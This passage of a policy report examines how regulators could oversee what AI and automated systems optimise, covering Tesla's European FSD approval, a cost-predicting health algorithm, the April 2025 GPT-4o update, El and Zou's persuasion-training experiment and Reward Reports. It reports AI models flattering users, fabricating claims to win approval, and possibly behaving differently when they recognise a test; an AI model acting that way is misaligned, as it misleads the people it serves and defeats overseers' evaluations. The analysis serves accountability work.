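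A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026), adds that the speed setting now returns to zero whenever the car starts, and that RDW saw no need to amend the original approval. That is reasonable for a reduction within a range RDW had already accepted. It also means the original approval allowed a setting that Germany considered too dangerous to support.

Ten EU countries had accepted the system by early November. EU-wide approval needs at least 15 countries representing enough of the population, and a vote may take place on 15 December, according to the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC)'s *Q&A* (2026). ETSC opposes hands-off assistance that starts manoeuvres by itself. In *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), it objected that the system seemed to go beyond even the forthcoming UN rules on driver assistance.

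### Blocked ambulances, added traffic and risk to pedestrians

A driverless car that stops whenever it is unsure may have an excellent crash record and still block an ambulance. Approval rules cover this. The European Commission's regulation requires vehicles to respond appropriately to emergency vehicles and to adapt to surrounding traffic, for example by not disrupting its flow. The draft UN regulation has a provision on unreasonable disruption. Under British guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), ordinary driving, such as waiting to turn across traffic, does not breach that provision. Another GlobalAutoRegs entry lists instructions that emergency crews may give with lights or sirens, such as to pull over or move out of the way.

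Suppose a robotaxi company's software sends empty cars to circle the city centre because it is designed to minimise passengers' waiting time. Each car may drive perfectly while the fleet slows everyone else down. The European Commission's regulation excludes "strategic functions such as trip scheduling" from its definition of the driving task, so an authority could approve the vehicle without examining the objective that causes the congestion. The regulation leaves EU countries free to regulate how such vehicles circulate. Ahsan and colleagues report that Texas law, by contrast, bars local governments from regulating driverless vehicles at all.

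The regulation also forbids the system to subordinate the lives of people outside the car to those of its occupants, or to weigh lives by personal characteristics. These rules apply to emergencies, but ordinary driving can also gradually shift risk onto people outside the car. Suppose human drivers in a city cause ten deaths a year among occupants and ten among pedestrians, and automated cars would cause two and fourteen. Total deaths would fall from 20 to 16, which meets a test of "overall" risk, although pedestrian deaths would rise by 40 per cent.

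### Average risk and measured outcomes

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who led the drafting of UL 4600, has long criticised safety targets based on average risk, partly because an average can hide a transfer of risk to people who gain nothing from the technology. A good average also doesn't excuse specific kinds of bad driving, such as regularly passing stopped school buses, even if the car halves deaths overall. Koopman argues that a safe car must also obey the law and avoid negligent driving and unfair transfers of risk.

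Average targets are also hard to verify before deployment. US drivers cause roughly one death per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it does better, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death. A major software update could make the earlier miles less relevant. RDW reported 24 million kilometres with no relevant incidents, according to Alvarez. By the same arithmetic, this excludes a rate higher than one incident per 8 million kilometres. That distance is useful for assessing common kinds of crash but far too short to show much about deaths. Human drivers were also supervising the cars.

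The argument for regulating a car's behaviour rather than its cost function is that its behaviour is what hurts people on the road. Two cars with very different cost-function weights may drive almost identically, and a learned system may have no short list of weights to inspect. A regulator that approved weights would also be designing the car, which performance standards are meant to avoid. This argument seems mostly right for physical safety, because crashes are easy to observe, investigators can often trace them to a particular vehicle, and a company cannot plausibly claim that its customers wanted them.

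The argument is strongest where crashes are frequent enough to measure. It would have given NHTSA little reason to act on rolling stops, since Tesla knew of no collisions. NHTSA had to rely on a rule about behaviour instead: legislators had required cars to stop at stop signs long before anyone built a driving profile. Road traffic has many such rules, so a regulator can often spot a bad trade-off without seeing the cost function, but there is no comparable rule for how long a feed should hold someone's attention.

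## A health-risk algorithm that predicted cost, and US certification of health software

Nearly everyone agrees that sicker patients should get more help, but sickness is hard to measure, so the makers of health software often predict something easier. In 2019 researchers found that a commercial algorithm US health systems used to choose patients for extra care was predicting each patient's health care costs. Black patients had to be sicker than White patients to get the same score.

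From January 2025, the US government's certification programme for health software required certified products to show users a list of facts about any predictive tools they supplied. In October 2026, the government decided to withdraw that requirement. The 2019 case is a good test of how much a hospital would have learned from the list.

### How the algorithm ranked patients

Many health systems run programmes that give intensive, often expensive help to patients with complex needs. Places are limited, so they buy software to find the patients who would benefit most. The algorithm in this case used a year of insurance records to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. It did not use race as an input. At the hospital in the study, patients with scores in the top 3 per cent were automatically identified for the programme.

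Cost has some merit as a proxy for need, because sick people usually cost more than healthy ones and insurers already hold the figures. But cost also depends on how much care a person manages to get. Black patients at the hospital cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so the algorithm gave them lower scores.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the scores with the health of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more signs of uncontrolled illness.

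The researchers then simulated a programme without this gap. They replaced White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until no such swaps were possible. This raised the Black share of the patients selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The simulation used illnesses that patients actually had, whereas a real algorithm has to predict them, so even a better algorithm could not be expected to reach 46.5 per cent.

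*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out that the findings come from one algorithm at one academic medical centre, which is a reasonable caution about the exact figures. However, the manufacturer found the same problem when it repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients across the country.

### Why an accuracy test would have passed it

Suppose two patients are competing for the last place in the programme. The figures are invented.

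| Patient | Chronic conditions | Predicted cost | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms A | 5 | $7,900 | $8,000 |
| Ms B | 4 | $8,300 | $8,200 |

Ms A is sicker than Ms B, but her care costs less because she lives far from a clinic and sees a doctor less often. The algorithm predicts both costs to within $100 and gives the place to Ms B. An assessor who compared predicted with actual costs would judge the algorithm accurate, even though the sicker patient missed out.

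A common fairness test, which checks whether errors are larger for Black patients than for White ones, would not have found the fault in the 2019 case either. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* notes that the models predicted costs equally well for both groups. A more accurate cost model would have had the same fault, because the costs reflected unequal access to care. An assessor could find it only by comparing the scores with something other than cost.

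### One dataset, three targets

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same data, changing only what each model learned to predict (the target variable). They then looked at who was in the top 3 per cent of each model's scores.

| Target variable | Black share of the highest-risk group |
|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1 per cent |
| Avoidable cost, such as emergency visits | 21.0 per cent |
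| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7 per cent |

The choice of target nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group. All three models predicted reasonably well, even on targets they had not been trained for, so accuracy gave little reason to prefer one. Annex IV of the EU AI Act does not require providers to compare targets in this way.

None of the targets measures need perfectly. A patient has to see a doctor to get a diagnosis, so a count of chronic conditions also understates the illness of people who get little care, though apparently by less than cost does. A simple count also treats mild asthma and heart failure alike. Deciding which of these faults matters least is partly a medical judgement and partly a question of what the programme is for. A hospital that only wanted to cut its spending might defend total cost as the target, but it could not then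 say the programme was for the patients in greatest need.

The researchers and the manufacturer also tried a target that combined cost with health. With this target, the excess illness among Black patients compared with White patients at the same score fell by 84 per cent.

Such comparisons can be made with little data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents a method for choosing among the same three targets and tests it on 1,024 patients, about 3 per cent of the available data. A large hospital has records for far more patients.

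### What certified software had to show

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, has run the certification programme since 2010. The programme is voluntary, but nearly all hospitals use certified software, which they rely on to take part in some Medicare programmes. The certificate covers the record-keeping software. ONC's slides *Decision Support Interventions (DSI) and Predictive Models* (2023) state that a decision-support tool inside the software "does not get certified".

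ONC's HTI-1 rule, published in January 2024, added requirements for predictive tools, which it defined broadly as technology that learns relationships from training data and uses them to produce a prediction, recommendation or similar output. The definition covers both administrative and clinical tools at any level of risk, so the cost algorithm would fit it. ONC cited the 2019 study when it explained which algorithms it wanted to cover. Under ONC's *decision support interventions* guidance, however, the developer decides whether a tool meets the definition.

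The main duty applied only to tools that the developer of the certified software supplied as part of its product, including tools from other companies. If a hospital bought the cost algorithm separately and connected it to its records, the certified software had to include a place to record the facts, but nobody had to enter them.

The developer had to give 31 facts in plain language about the tools it supplied. These facts fall into nine groups, and the full list is often called a model card.

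| Group | Facts | What they might reveal about the cost algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Developer, funder, the value produced and its type | The target, if the description is exact |
| Purpose | Intended use, patients, users and role in decisions | That hospitals use it to find patients who need extra care |
| Cautions | Unsuitable uses, known risks and limits | The difference between cost and need, if the developer admits it |
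| Development | Who is in the training data, and which demographic and social facts the model uses | That race is not an input |
| Fairness process | How the developer tried to make the output fair and reduce bias | Possibly the choice of target |
| External validation | Who tested the tool on other data, and how | Little, if the test was of cost predictions |
| Performance | Measures of validity and fairness, and studies of effects on patients | The problem, if such a study exists |
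| Monitoring | Checks after installation, and their results | Little, for the same reason |
| Updates | How often the developer updates and corrects the tool | Nothing |

The entry on output comes closest to stating the objective. A good answer would be "predicted medical costs over the next year", because a reader could immediately see that this differs from the stated purpose of finding patients in need. But a developer might write only that the tool produces a risk score from 0 to 100, which is true but leaves out what the score predicts.

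ONC's explanation of the rule could support either answer. When some companies objected that the definition of a model's target was a trade secret, ONC replied that it wanted only a general description of the output, such as the likelihood that a recently discharged patient would be readmitted. By that standard, a developer whose model predicts cost should say so. But ONC also said that the list was not meant to include specific details of how developers define their output variables, so a developer could argue that "risk" was a sufficient description.

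The list did not require developers to explain why they had chosen the target, though a conscientious developer could do so in the entries on fairness. ONC set no required measures of fairness, so a developer could simply report that its cost predictions were equally accurate for Black and White patients, which was true of the flawed algorithm.

*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* already included a better question, about whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs, and used the cost algorithm as its example. ONC drew on more than a dozen published reporting guidelines when it wrote its list, and including this question would have added little work.

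Developers could also mark some entries on the list as unavailable, including outside validation and studies of effects on patients, the entries most likely to expose a bad proxy. They did have to state the output and the intended use. ONC did not require anyone to read the list or require developers to publish it, although users were free to discuss it publicly. It did require developers to manage the risks of the tools they supplied and publish a summary of how they did so.

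### The decision to withdraw the list

In December 2025 ONC proposed to remove 34 of the programme's 60 criteria, revise seven others and drop the model card. It published the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), known as HTI-5, on 28 October 2026. ONC had scaled the plan back, according to Landi (2026) in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, and it removed only 14 criteria, but it still dropped the model card. From 28 December, developers will no longer have to provide the 31 facts or manage the risks of their predictive tools under the programme (Nonalgorithmic, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*, 2026).

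ONC mainly argued that the list did not work. In the proposal, it said that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the facts, and that it knew of no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had accessed, recorded or changed one. It had also found no evidence that the list helped health care organisations choose or use AI better. It also said that the burden discouraged innovation, and that companies outside the programme sold similar tools without having to disclose anything. In the final rule, according to Nonalgorithmic, it said that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal rule against discrimination in health care.

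A large majority of the public comments on the model card opposed removing it. The California Department of Justice (2026) argued that if hospitals found the cards hard to use, ONC should improve them. It also rejected the complaint about uneven treatment, arguing that the programme's standards influence the whole industry because nearly all hospitals use certified products.

ONC is probably right that few doctors read model cards while working. But, as some commenters pointed out, the more natural readers are the hospital staff who buy software and review its safety. They may need to read a card only once, before signing a contract, and they have little reason to report publicly that they did. The requirement had also been in force for less than a year when ONC proposed to end it, so researchers had had little time to study its effects.

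The point about uneven treatment is stronger. A hospital comparing a tool built into its records software with one from a start-up might have had the listed facts about only the first. Withdrawing the list treats the two tools more equally, but the hospital is no longer guaranteed those facts about either.

The savings are hard to weigh because ONC's estimate of $1.55 billion covers the whole rule and does not show what the model cards cost. The EHR Association (2026), which represents makers of health-record software, welcomed several of the changes to certification but was still studying the rule when it commented.

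California cited the cost algorithm as evidence for keeping the cards. The case supports disclosure in general, but it supports this particular list less strongly, because a developer could have completed the list without using the word "cost". Hospitals are losing a required description of the output that they could question, and a place in federal rules where ONC might later have added a question about the target.

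### Medical device review and discrimination law

FDA review would very probably not cover the cost algorithm. US law does not count software for the administrative support of a health care facility as a medical device. The law's examples of such software include managing the health of patient populations and analysing past insurance claims to predict future use of services, which is much the same as what the cost algorithm did. The law also excludes some software that advises doctors, if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. These exclusions put many of the predictive tools inside health records outside FDA review, yet ONC is leaving those tools partly to the FDA.

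The rule against discrimination in Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify decision-support tools with inputs that measure race, sex, age or certain other characteristics. The cost algorithm used age and sex, so a hospital should have identified it. But staff who looked only for a race variable would have found none, and might have concluded that the tool could not discriminate by race. The rule applies to the hospital, which did not choose cost as the algorithm's target. California argues that hospitals will find it harder to comply without model cards.

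### How hospitals check the tools they buy

California's attorney general began asking hospitals about their algorithms in August 2022. According to the department's 2026 letter, many replied that they relied on the vendor's assessment that a tool was ethical and unbiased. They generally had little insight into how vendors built their models, and said that vendors often treated important information as proprietary. Some had removed race from the data but did not report checking whether this reduced or worsened bias. The inquiry began before the HTI-1 list existed, and the letter does not give the number of hospitals. The letter is therefore better evidence that hospitals needed information than that the list supplied it.

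More recent evidence is mostly about what hospitals want. The same letter cites a March 2025 survey by the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems, technology companies and others. About 90 per cent of more than 150 respondents rated AI transparency as important. However, they were members of an organisation that promotes responsible AI, and the rating did not commit them to anything. The coalition has also introduced its own model cards in 36 health systems, which is stronger evidence and suggests that some buyers will use a card without a federal rule. In June 2026, health care organisations were still asking the government for help in evaluating AI tools, according to *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* (Olsen, 2026).

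Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 facts into their purchase contracts and to ask for them again after each update. A hospital that does this could also require the vendor to state the target variable and the alternatives it tried, which ONC left out. A large hospital system may have the bargaining power to insist, but a small rural hospital may have to accept the vendor's standard terms.

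Records from a Medicare pilot show what a buyer can learn by checking results. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, is using AI in six states to help decide whether to approve certain treatments in advance. It pays the vendors partly from the savings on denials, so they earn more when they refuse more. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained the records through a lawsuit. According to Nonalgorithmic's account of them, the AI in Texas approved 62 per cent of requests, and the figure rose to 84 per cent after clinicians reviewed the cases. The clinicians therefore approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not.

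A hospital could check a risk score in a similar way, by comparing how ill patients with the same score are. It would need only the scores and its own medical records, with no disclosure from the vendor. If one group was consistently sicker than others at the same score, the hospital would have good reason to ask the vendor what the score predicts.

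## The ChatGPT update of April 2025 that made the model flatter users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT supplied them. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

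Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear instead of what is true and helpful. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time, according to OpenAI's first account of the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), describes how the company trained the update, tested it and decided to release it.

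### The new reward signal

ChatGPT's models get much of their manner from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that uses reward signals. These signals measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published statement of how its models should behave. OpenAI acknowledges that its choice and weighting of the signals shape the model's behaviour.

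The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI defended the signal by saying that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, because people may give one to an answer that was right or merely pleasant. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and other changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

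Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a business plan with a serious flaw. The scores below are invented.

| Answer | Primary signal | Thumbs signal | Total if weighted 80:20 | Total if weighted 50:50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the flaw | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Praises the plan | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

Training favours the flattering answer over the candid one once the thumbs signal has more than 40 per cent of the weight. The primary signal's scores stay the same, and the model can learn to flatter even if nobody at the company wants it to. OpenAI does not give the real weights in either of its accounts.

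It is also uncertain how much the thumbs signal contributed to the flattery. In its first account, OpenAI describes thumbs ratings as a normal part of how it teaches its models, so it may have used them before in some other way. It had assessed the update's changes individually, and each had looked beneficial. Neither account mentions a version trained with everything except the thumbs signal, which would have been the obvious way to measure the signal's effect.

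### Why the update passed its tests

OpenAI ran the update through its standard tests of mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results were generally good. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, though OpenAI also tested answers on subjects such as suicide and health. No release test measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk for some time, had researchers working on emotional reliance, and explicitly discouraged sycophancy in its Model Spec.

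OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use with those of other users. The users seemed to like the update. But counting thumbs-up ratings cannot show that a model has learned to get them by being less honest. The health-cost algorithm would have passed an accuracy test for the same reason.

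The only warning came from expert testers, employees who talk to each new model before launch. Some felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. Nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI chose favourable numbers over their impressions and launched the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

When OpenAI decided to release the update, it relied on the metrics least suited to detecting flattery. The decision is easier to criticise in hindsight. A company that cancelled an update whenever a few testers disliked its tone would release very little, and experts can dislike changes that users are right to welcome.

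### The withdrawal and the new release process

OpenAI started releasing the update on Thursday 24 April. It did not announce the update prominently because it expected the effects to be fairly subtle. On Sunday night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

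No certifier could have worked that fast, which is an argument for releasing updates and watching them closely. However, people noticed the problem with this update because the flattery was blatant, and a model that was only slightly too agreeable could have stayed in use for months.

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, consider letting volunteers try some updates early, and announce even small updates and state their known limitations.

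In its first account of the update, OpenAI had also promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That is probably a better proxy than an instant rating, but flattery can also keep users satisfied for a long time. None of its promises involved publishing the reward signals or letting an outsider check them.

### What laboratories now report about flattery

AI companies publish system cards with their major models, which describe the tests they ran and the results. In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports much less sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Measuring both makes sense because a developer could eliminate flattery by training a model to disparage everything.

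According to the same card, Sonnet 5 was significantly more likely than earlier models to mention that it might be under evaluation, and it appeared largely able to distinguish tests from real use internally. Anthropic has so far found only modest effects on behaviour, but a model that can recognise a sycophancy test might be more candid in the test than with a customer.

Real conversations avoid this problem. Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 9 per cent of chats in which people sought guidance from Claude, and in 25 per cent of those about relationships. It created new training data from the situations where Claude was most likely to flatter people, and the rate in relationship guidance halved between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The two models may differ in other ways, so the new data may not account for the whole drop.

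Laboratories report less directly on dependence. The system cards for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 include user wellbeing among their standard safety tests. Anthropic's post about protecting users focuses on sycophancy and on suicide and self-harm. A model could do well on both while people came to rely on it more than they wanted to. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra applies age-appropriate limits more consistently for users under 18, which may protect some of the people most at risk. OpenAI also cautions, in a note on the alignment tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings, and this applies equally to tests for flattery.

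All of these results come from tests that the companies chose and ran themselves. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an outside audit of how chatbots respond to delusional users, notes that little is clear about how chatbots behave across hundreds of millions of people, and even less about how they affect people's beliefs and mental health.

### Models trained to win over an audience

The GPT-4o incident is a single case in which several things changed at once. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) ran a more controlled experiment on whether training a model to win people's approval makes it less honest.

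El and Zou used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and gave them three tasks: writing sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. A model wrote two messages about the same item. Twenty simulated people, each with a different life story and played by GPT-4o-mini, commented on the messages and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model on the messages that the majority preferred. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

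For each task they trained on 1,024 items and tested on another 1,024. They measured success by how often the simulated audience preferred the trained model's message to the original model's, so 50 per cent means no improvement. GPT-4o checked the messages for false or harmful content. The table shows the results of the second training method.

| Task | Model | Contests won after training | Messages with false claims, before | Messages with false claims, after |
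|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, even though El and Zou had instructed the models to stay truthful. Populist rhetoric in campaign statements and encouragement of harmful behaviour in social media posts also increased in both models. In one example, the original model's pitch for a watch case did not mention the material, while the trained model's pitch described "soft and flexible silicone", a detail that was not in the product description. An inspector who read only the pitch would have had no reason to doubt that claim.

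The headline figures in the abstract need some care. The largest, a 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation on social media, is Qwen's increase from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent, or about three more posts in every hundred. For elections, the abstract pairs a 4.9 per cent gain in vote share with a 22.3 per cent rise in disinformation, but these figures come from different models, Llama and Qwen respectively. Comparing figures from the same model still supports the main finding, though less neatly. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading with almost no gain in sales, and Llama's social media posts became more popular and more accurate.

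El and Zou also checked whether the simulated audience was a fair guide to real people by showing human participants pairs of sales pitches. The participants preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 per cent, very close to its result in the simulation. This is good evidence that the training made the pitches more persuasive. But the participants were not buying anything, so they could not discover a false claim after a purchase and leave a bad review. El and Zou point out that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrication, which might make dishonesty less rewarding.

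The results also depended on how they simulated the audience. When they replaced the life stories with demographic profiles, which gave only facts such as age, education and income, training again made the models more successful. Misleading sales pitches still increased by an average of 18.0 per cent and populist rhetoric by 19.3 per cent, but on average election disinformation did not change and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. The main comparison was with the original model, not with one trained on randomly chosen messages, so some of the change could come from additional training of any kind.

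False claims mostly increased in the experiment even though nobody rewarded them directly. This makes OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o incident more plausible but does not confirm it.

When El and Zou tried to train an OpenAI model in the same way, OpenAI's service rejected the election task but had no comparable restriction on sales or social media engagement. A supplier can therefore refuse some kinds of optimisation before they happen, although OpenAI was screening for political content, not for the objective.

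### What the AI Act requires providers to record

The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, a few months too late to cover the GPT-4o update. *Annex XI* requires providers of such models to document, among other things, the training methods, the key design choices and the reasons for them, and "what the model is designed to optimise for". The wording is almost the same as in the rules for high-risk systems, but adds "as applicable".

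Providers can demonstrate compliance with these rules by following the accompanying Code of Practice, which includes a *Model Documentation Form*. The form recommends about 400 words on the training process, including what the model is designed to optimise for, and another 200 on how and why the provider made its key choices. Its sample answer describes a model that first learns to predict the next word and is then trained on "a dataset of human preferences" to align it with human values and make it more useful.

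OpenAI could have given much the same answer before and after the April update, since thumbs ratings are human preferences and OpenAI hoped they would make the model more useful. The form would need to require a list of the reward signals and their weights to reveal the change. A conscientious provider could fit that list into 400 words, but the sample answer suggests that providers don't have to include it.

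Few people would see the answer in any case. The EU's AI Office can request it, and national authorities can request it through the Office, but each request must give a legal basis and cover only what is strictly necessary for their work. The recipients must keep it confidential. Companies that build products on the model receive other parts of the form but not this one, and the public receives none of it. Neither a school that bought a tutoring app built on GPT-4o nor the app's developer would have had a right to learn that users' ratings had gained influence over the model's responses.

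### Whether the Code of Practice would have caught the update

Working groups led by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake drafted the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Its safety and security chapter, which applies to the most capable models, commits signatories to assessing four specified risks. Three of these (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and large-scale cyberattacks) have little to do with flattery.

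The fourth, harmful manipulation, is closer to what happened with the GPT-4o update, but the Code defines it as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" that targets large populations or important decision-makers. The update distorted some people's beliefs without any strategy on OpenAI's part.

The Code also requires signatories to look for other systemic risks, for example to public mental health. A provider could object that a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and that even a fairly weak model can flatter people. The counterargument is that, under the Code, a model's reach can increase a risk, and few products have ever reached 500 million people a week. An authority could reasonably accept either argument.

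The rule on updates is the most promising part. A signatory must send the AI Office a report on each model, explaining why its risks are acceptable. If a deliberate change to the model materially undermines that explanation, the signatory must complete a new risk assessment before releasing the change. Further training that materially alters the model's tendencies is one of the Code's examples of such a change. This trigger is better than those in many other schemes because it depends on how the model behaves rather than on whether its intended purpose has changed.

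Even so, it would probably not have stopped the April update. The signatory decides whether a change is material. OpenAI expected this one to be subtle, had good test results and had no test for the behaviour that went wrong. If OpenAI had updated its report, it would have had five business days after approving the new version to give the AI Office access. By then OpenAI might already have withdrawn the update.

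Other provisions could have helped afterwards. Signatories must report serious harm to a person's mental or physical health within 15 days of learning that their model was involved, and a death within 10 days. They must also give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, and the evaluators could then run their own sycophancy tests.

The Code's rules on responsibility might even have affected the launch decision. A provider can satisfy them by putting a senior manager who does not run research or products in charge of monitoring risk, and that manager might have taken the testers' doubts more seriously. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how providers should divide these duties and includes a checklist. But the duties concern systemic risks, so they would have mattered only if OpenAI had already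 classed flattery as one.

A harmonised standard could fill some of these gaps, but as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models, according to European Parliament Research. The Commission presents the Code as a comparable tool, but following it does not give a provider the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would. Certifying OpenAI's management of AI would not have helped much either, since the company had a release process and followed it.

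A narrower rule would have had a better chance. It would require a provider that adds a reward signal, or substantially changes the weight of one, to train a version without the change and compare the two on behaviour the signal might encourage, such as flattery in the case of thumbs ratings. Testers could give both versions the same weak essay, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's, and see how much the praise differed. The extra training would cost money, and a provider that releases frequent updates would want to limit the rule to large changes. The rule would also not detect a model that had learned something other than what its developer rewarded.

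### The state lawsuits of October 2026

At least eight US states sued OpenAI in October 2026 under their consumer protection laws. They allege that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). They also allege that the chatbot reinforced users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. No court has ruled on these claims. OpenAI responded that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect.

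Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the allegations may all concern events before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The states answer that it is far from clear the current version is any less dangerous.

OpenAI's accounts of the April 2025 update do not support the claim that the company made ChatGPT agreeable on purpose in that update. They describe the flattery as an unintended result that the company reversed within days. They do show that OpenAI rewarded answers for pleasing users and launched the update partly because users liked it. To establish what the company intended more generally, the states would need its records of which reward signals it used, how it weighted them and what its staff said about the effects. In a US lawsuit, the states can ask the court to order OpenAI to produce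 those records, whether or not any standard required the company to keep them.

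## Reward Reports, a proposal to document what a system optimises

Developers could record their reward signals, the weights on those signals and the reasons for both while they build a system, so that nobody would need a lawsuit to obtain them. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022), a policy paper for the University of California, Berkeley, proposed Reward Reports for this purpose. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022, revised 2023) then supplied a template with four worked examples.

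According to the policy paper, the main risks of ordinary machine learning lie in a model's outputs, such as unfair decisions. In systems that learn by trial and error, the risks start earlier, when designers specify the task. The long-term goal is to certify such systems for particular fields, such as road traffic, with Reward Reports as part of the procedure.

### Actions, rewards and time

The template uses terms from reinforcement learning, in which a system takes an action, receives a reward and adjusts its behaviour to get more. Many recommender systems, such as the two-post feed, are simpler, but Gilbert and colleagues describe them as reinforcement learning. Each choice of post is an action, the weighted score is the reward, and retraining on users' reactions changes later choices. A description of the prediction model alone would leave out the reward, even though the same traffic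 model will suggest different routes depending on whether the designers want to save time or fuel.

Designers also choose how far ahead a system looks. A common formula for the total it tries to maximise is:

total = r₀ + γ × r₁ + γ² × r₂ + … (up to step H)

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and so on. H is the horizon, the last step that counts. The discount factor γ (gamma) is above 0 and at most 1, and a lower value makes later rewards count for less.

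Suppose a feed's reward is minutes of use. If it shows quarrelsome posts, the user stays for 10 minutes today but is put off, and stays for only 6 on each of the next two days. If it shows calm posts, the user stays for 8 minutes every day.

| Setting | Quarrelsome selection | Calm selection |
|---|---|---|
| Today only | 10 | 8 |
| Three days, γ = 0.5 | 14.5 | 14 |
| Three days, γ = 0.9 | 20.3 | 21.7 |

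The system picks the calm selection only if it looks ahead and gives the next two days enough weight. "This feed maximises minutes of use" would be true in all three cases, so a useful statement of the objective has to include the horizon and the discount. But a longer horizon isn't always safer. The policy paper points out that a system that cannot plan ahead is also less able to manipulate people over time.

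The Reward Reports proposal also distinguishes three types of feedback by what changes. Control feedback is the system's reaction to what it observes, such as showing a different post after a user scrolls past one. Behaviour feedback changes the rule the system uses to choose, as when the operator retrains the feed. Exogenous feedback changes the world around the system, as when people who post sharpen their tone to attract comments. Designers can rarely predict exogenous feedback well enough to include it in the reward, which is the main reason the proposal calls for developers to keep updating the document after release.

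### The six sections of the template

The first section of a Reward Report, *system details*, names the operator and gives the dates when the current reward applies. This ties the report to a reward instead of a software version.

In the *optimisation intent* section, the developer describes the goal in words and explains why a system that learns from data suits it better than fixed rules. The developer also lists the performance metrics that make up the reward and the reasons for choosing them. The section also covers oversight metrics, which the operator monitors but does not include in the reward, and known cases in which similar systems earned high rewards in unwanted ways.

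The *institutional interface* section covers the people and organisations that the system affects, and how they can contest its decisions.

The *implementation* section contains the most precise question about the objective. If the reward combines several terms, the developer must say how it scales them and how it chose that scaling. For a feed, the scaling is the weight given to each term. The developer also explains how it measures each term and how often it retrains the system.

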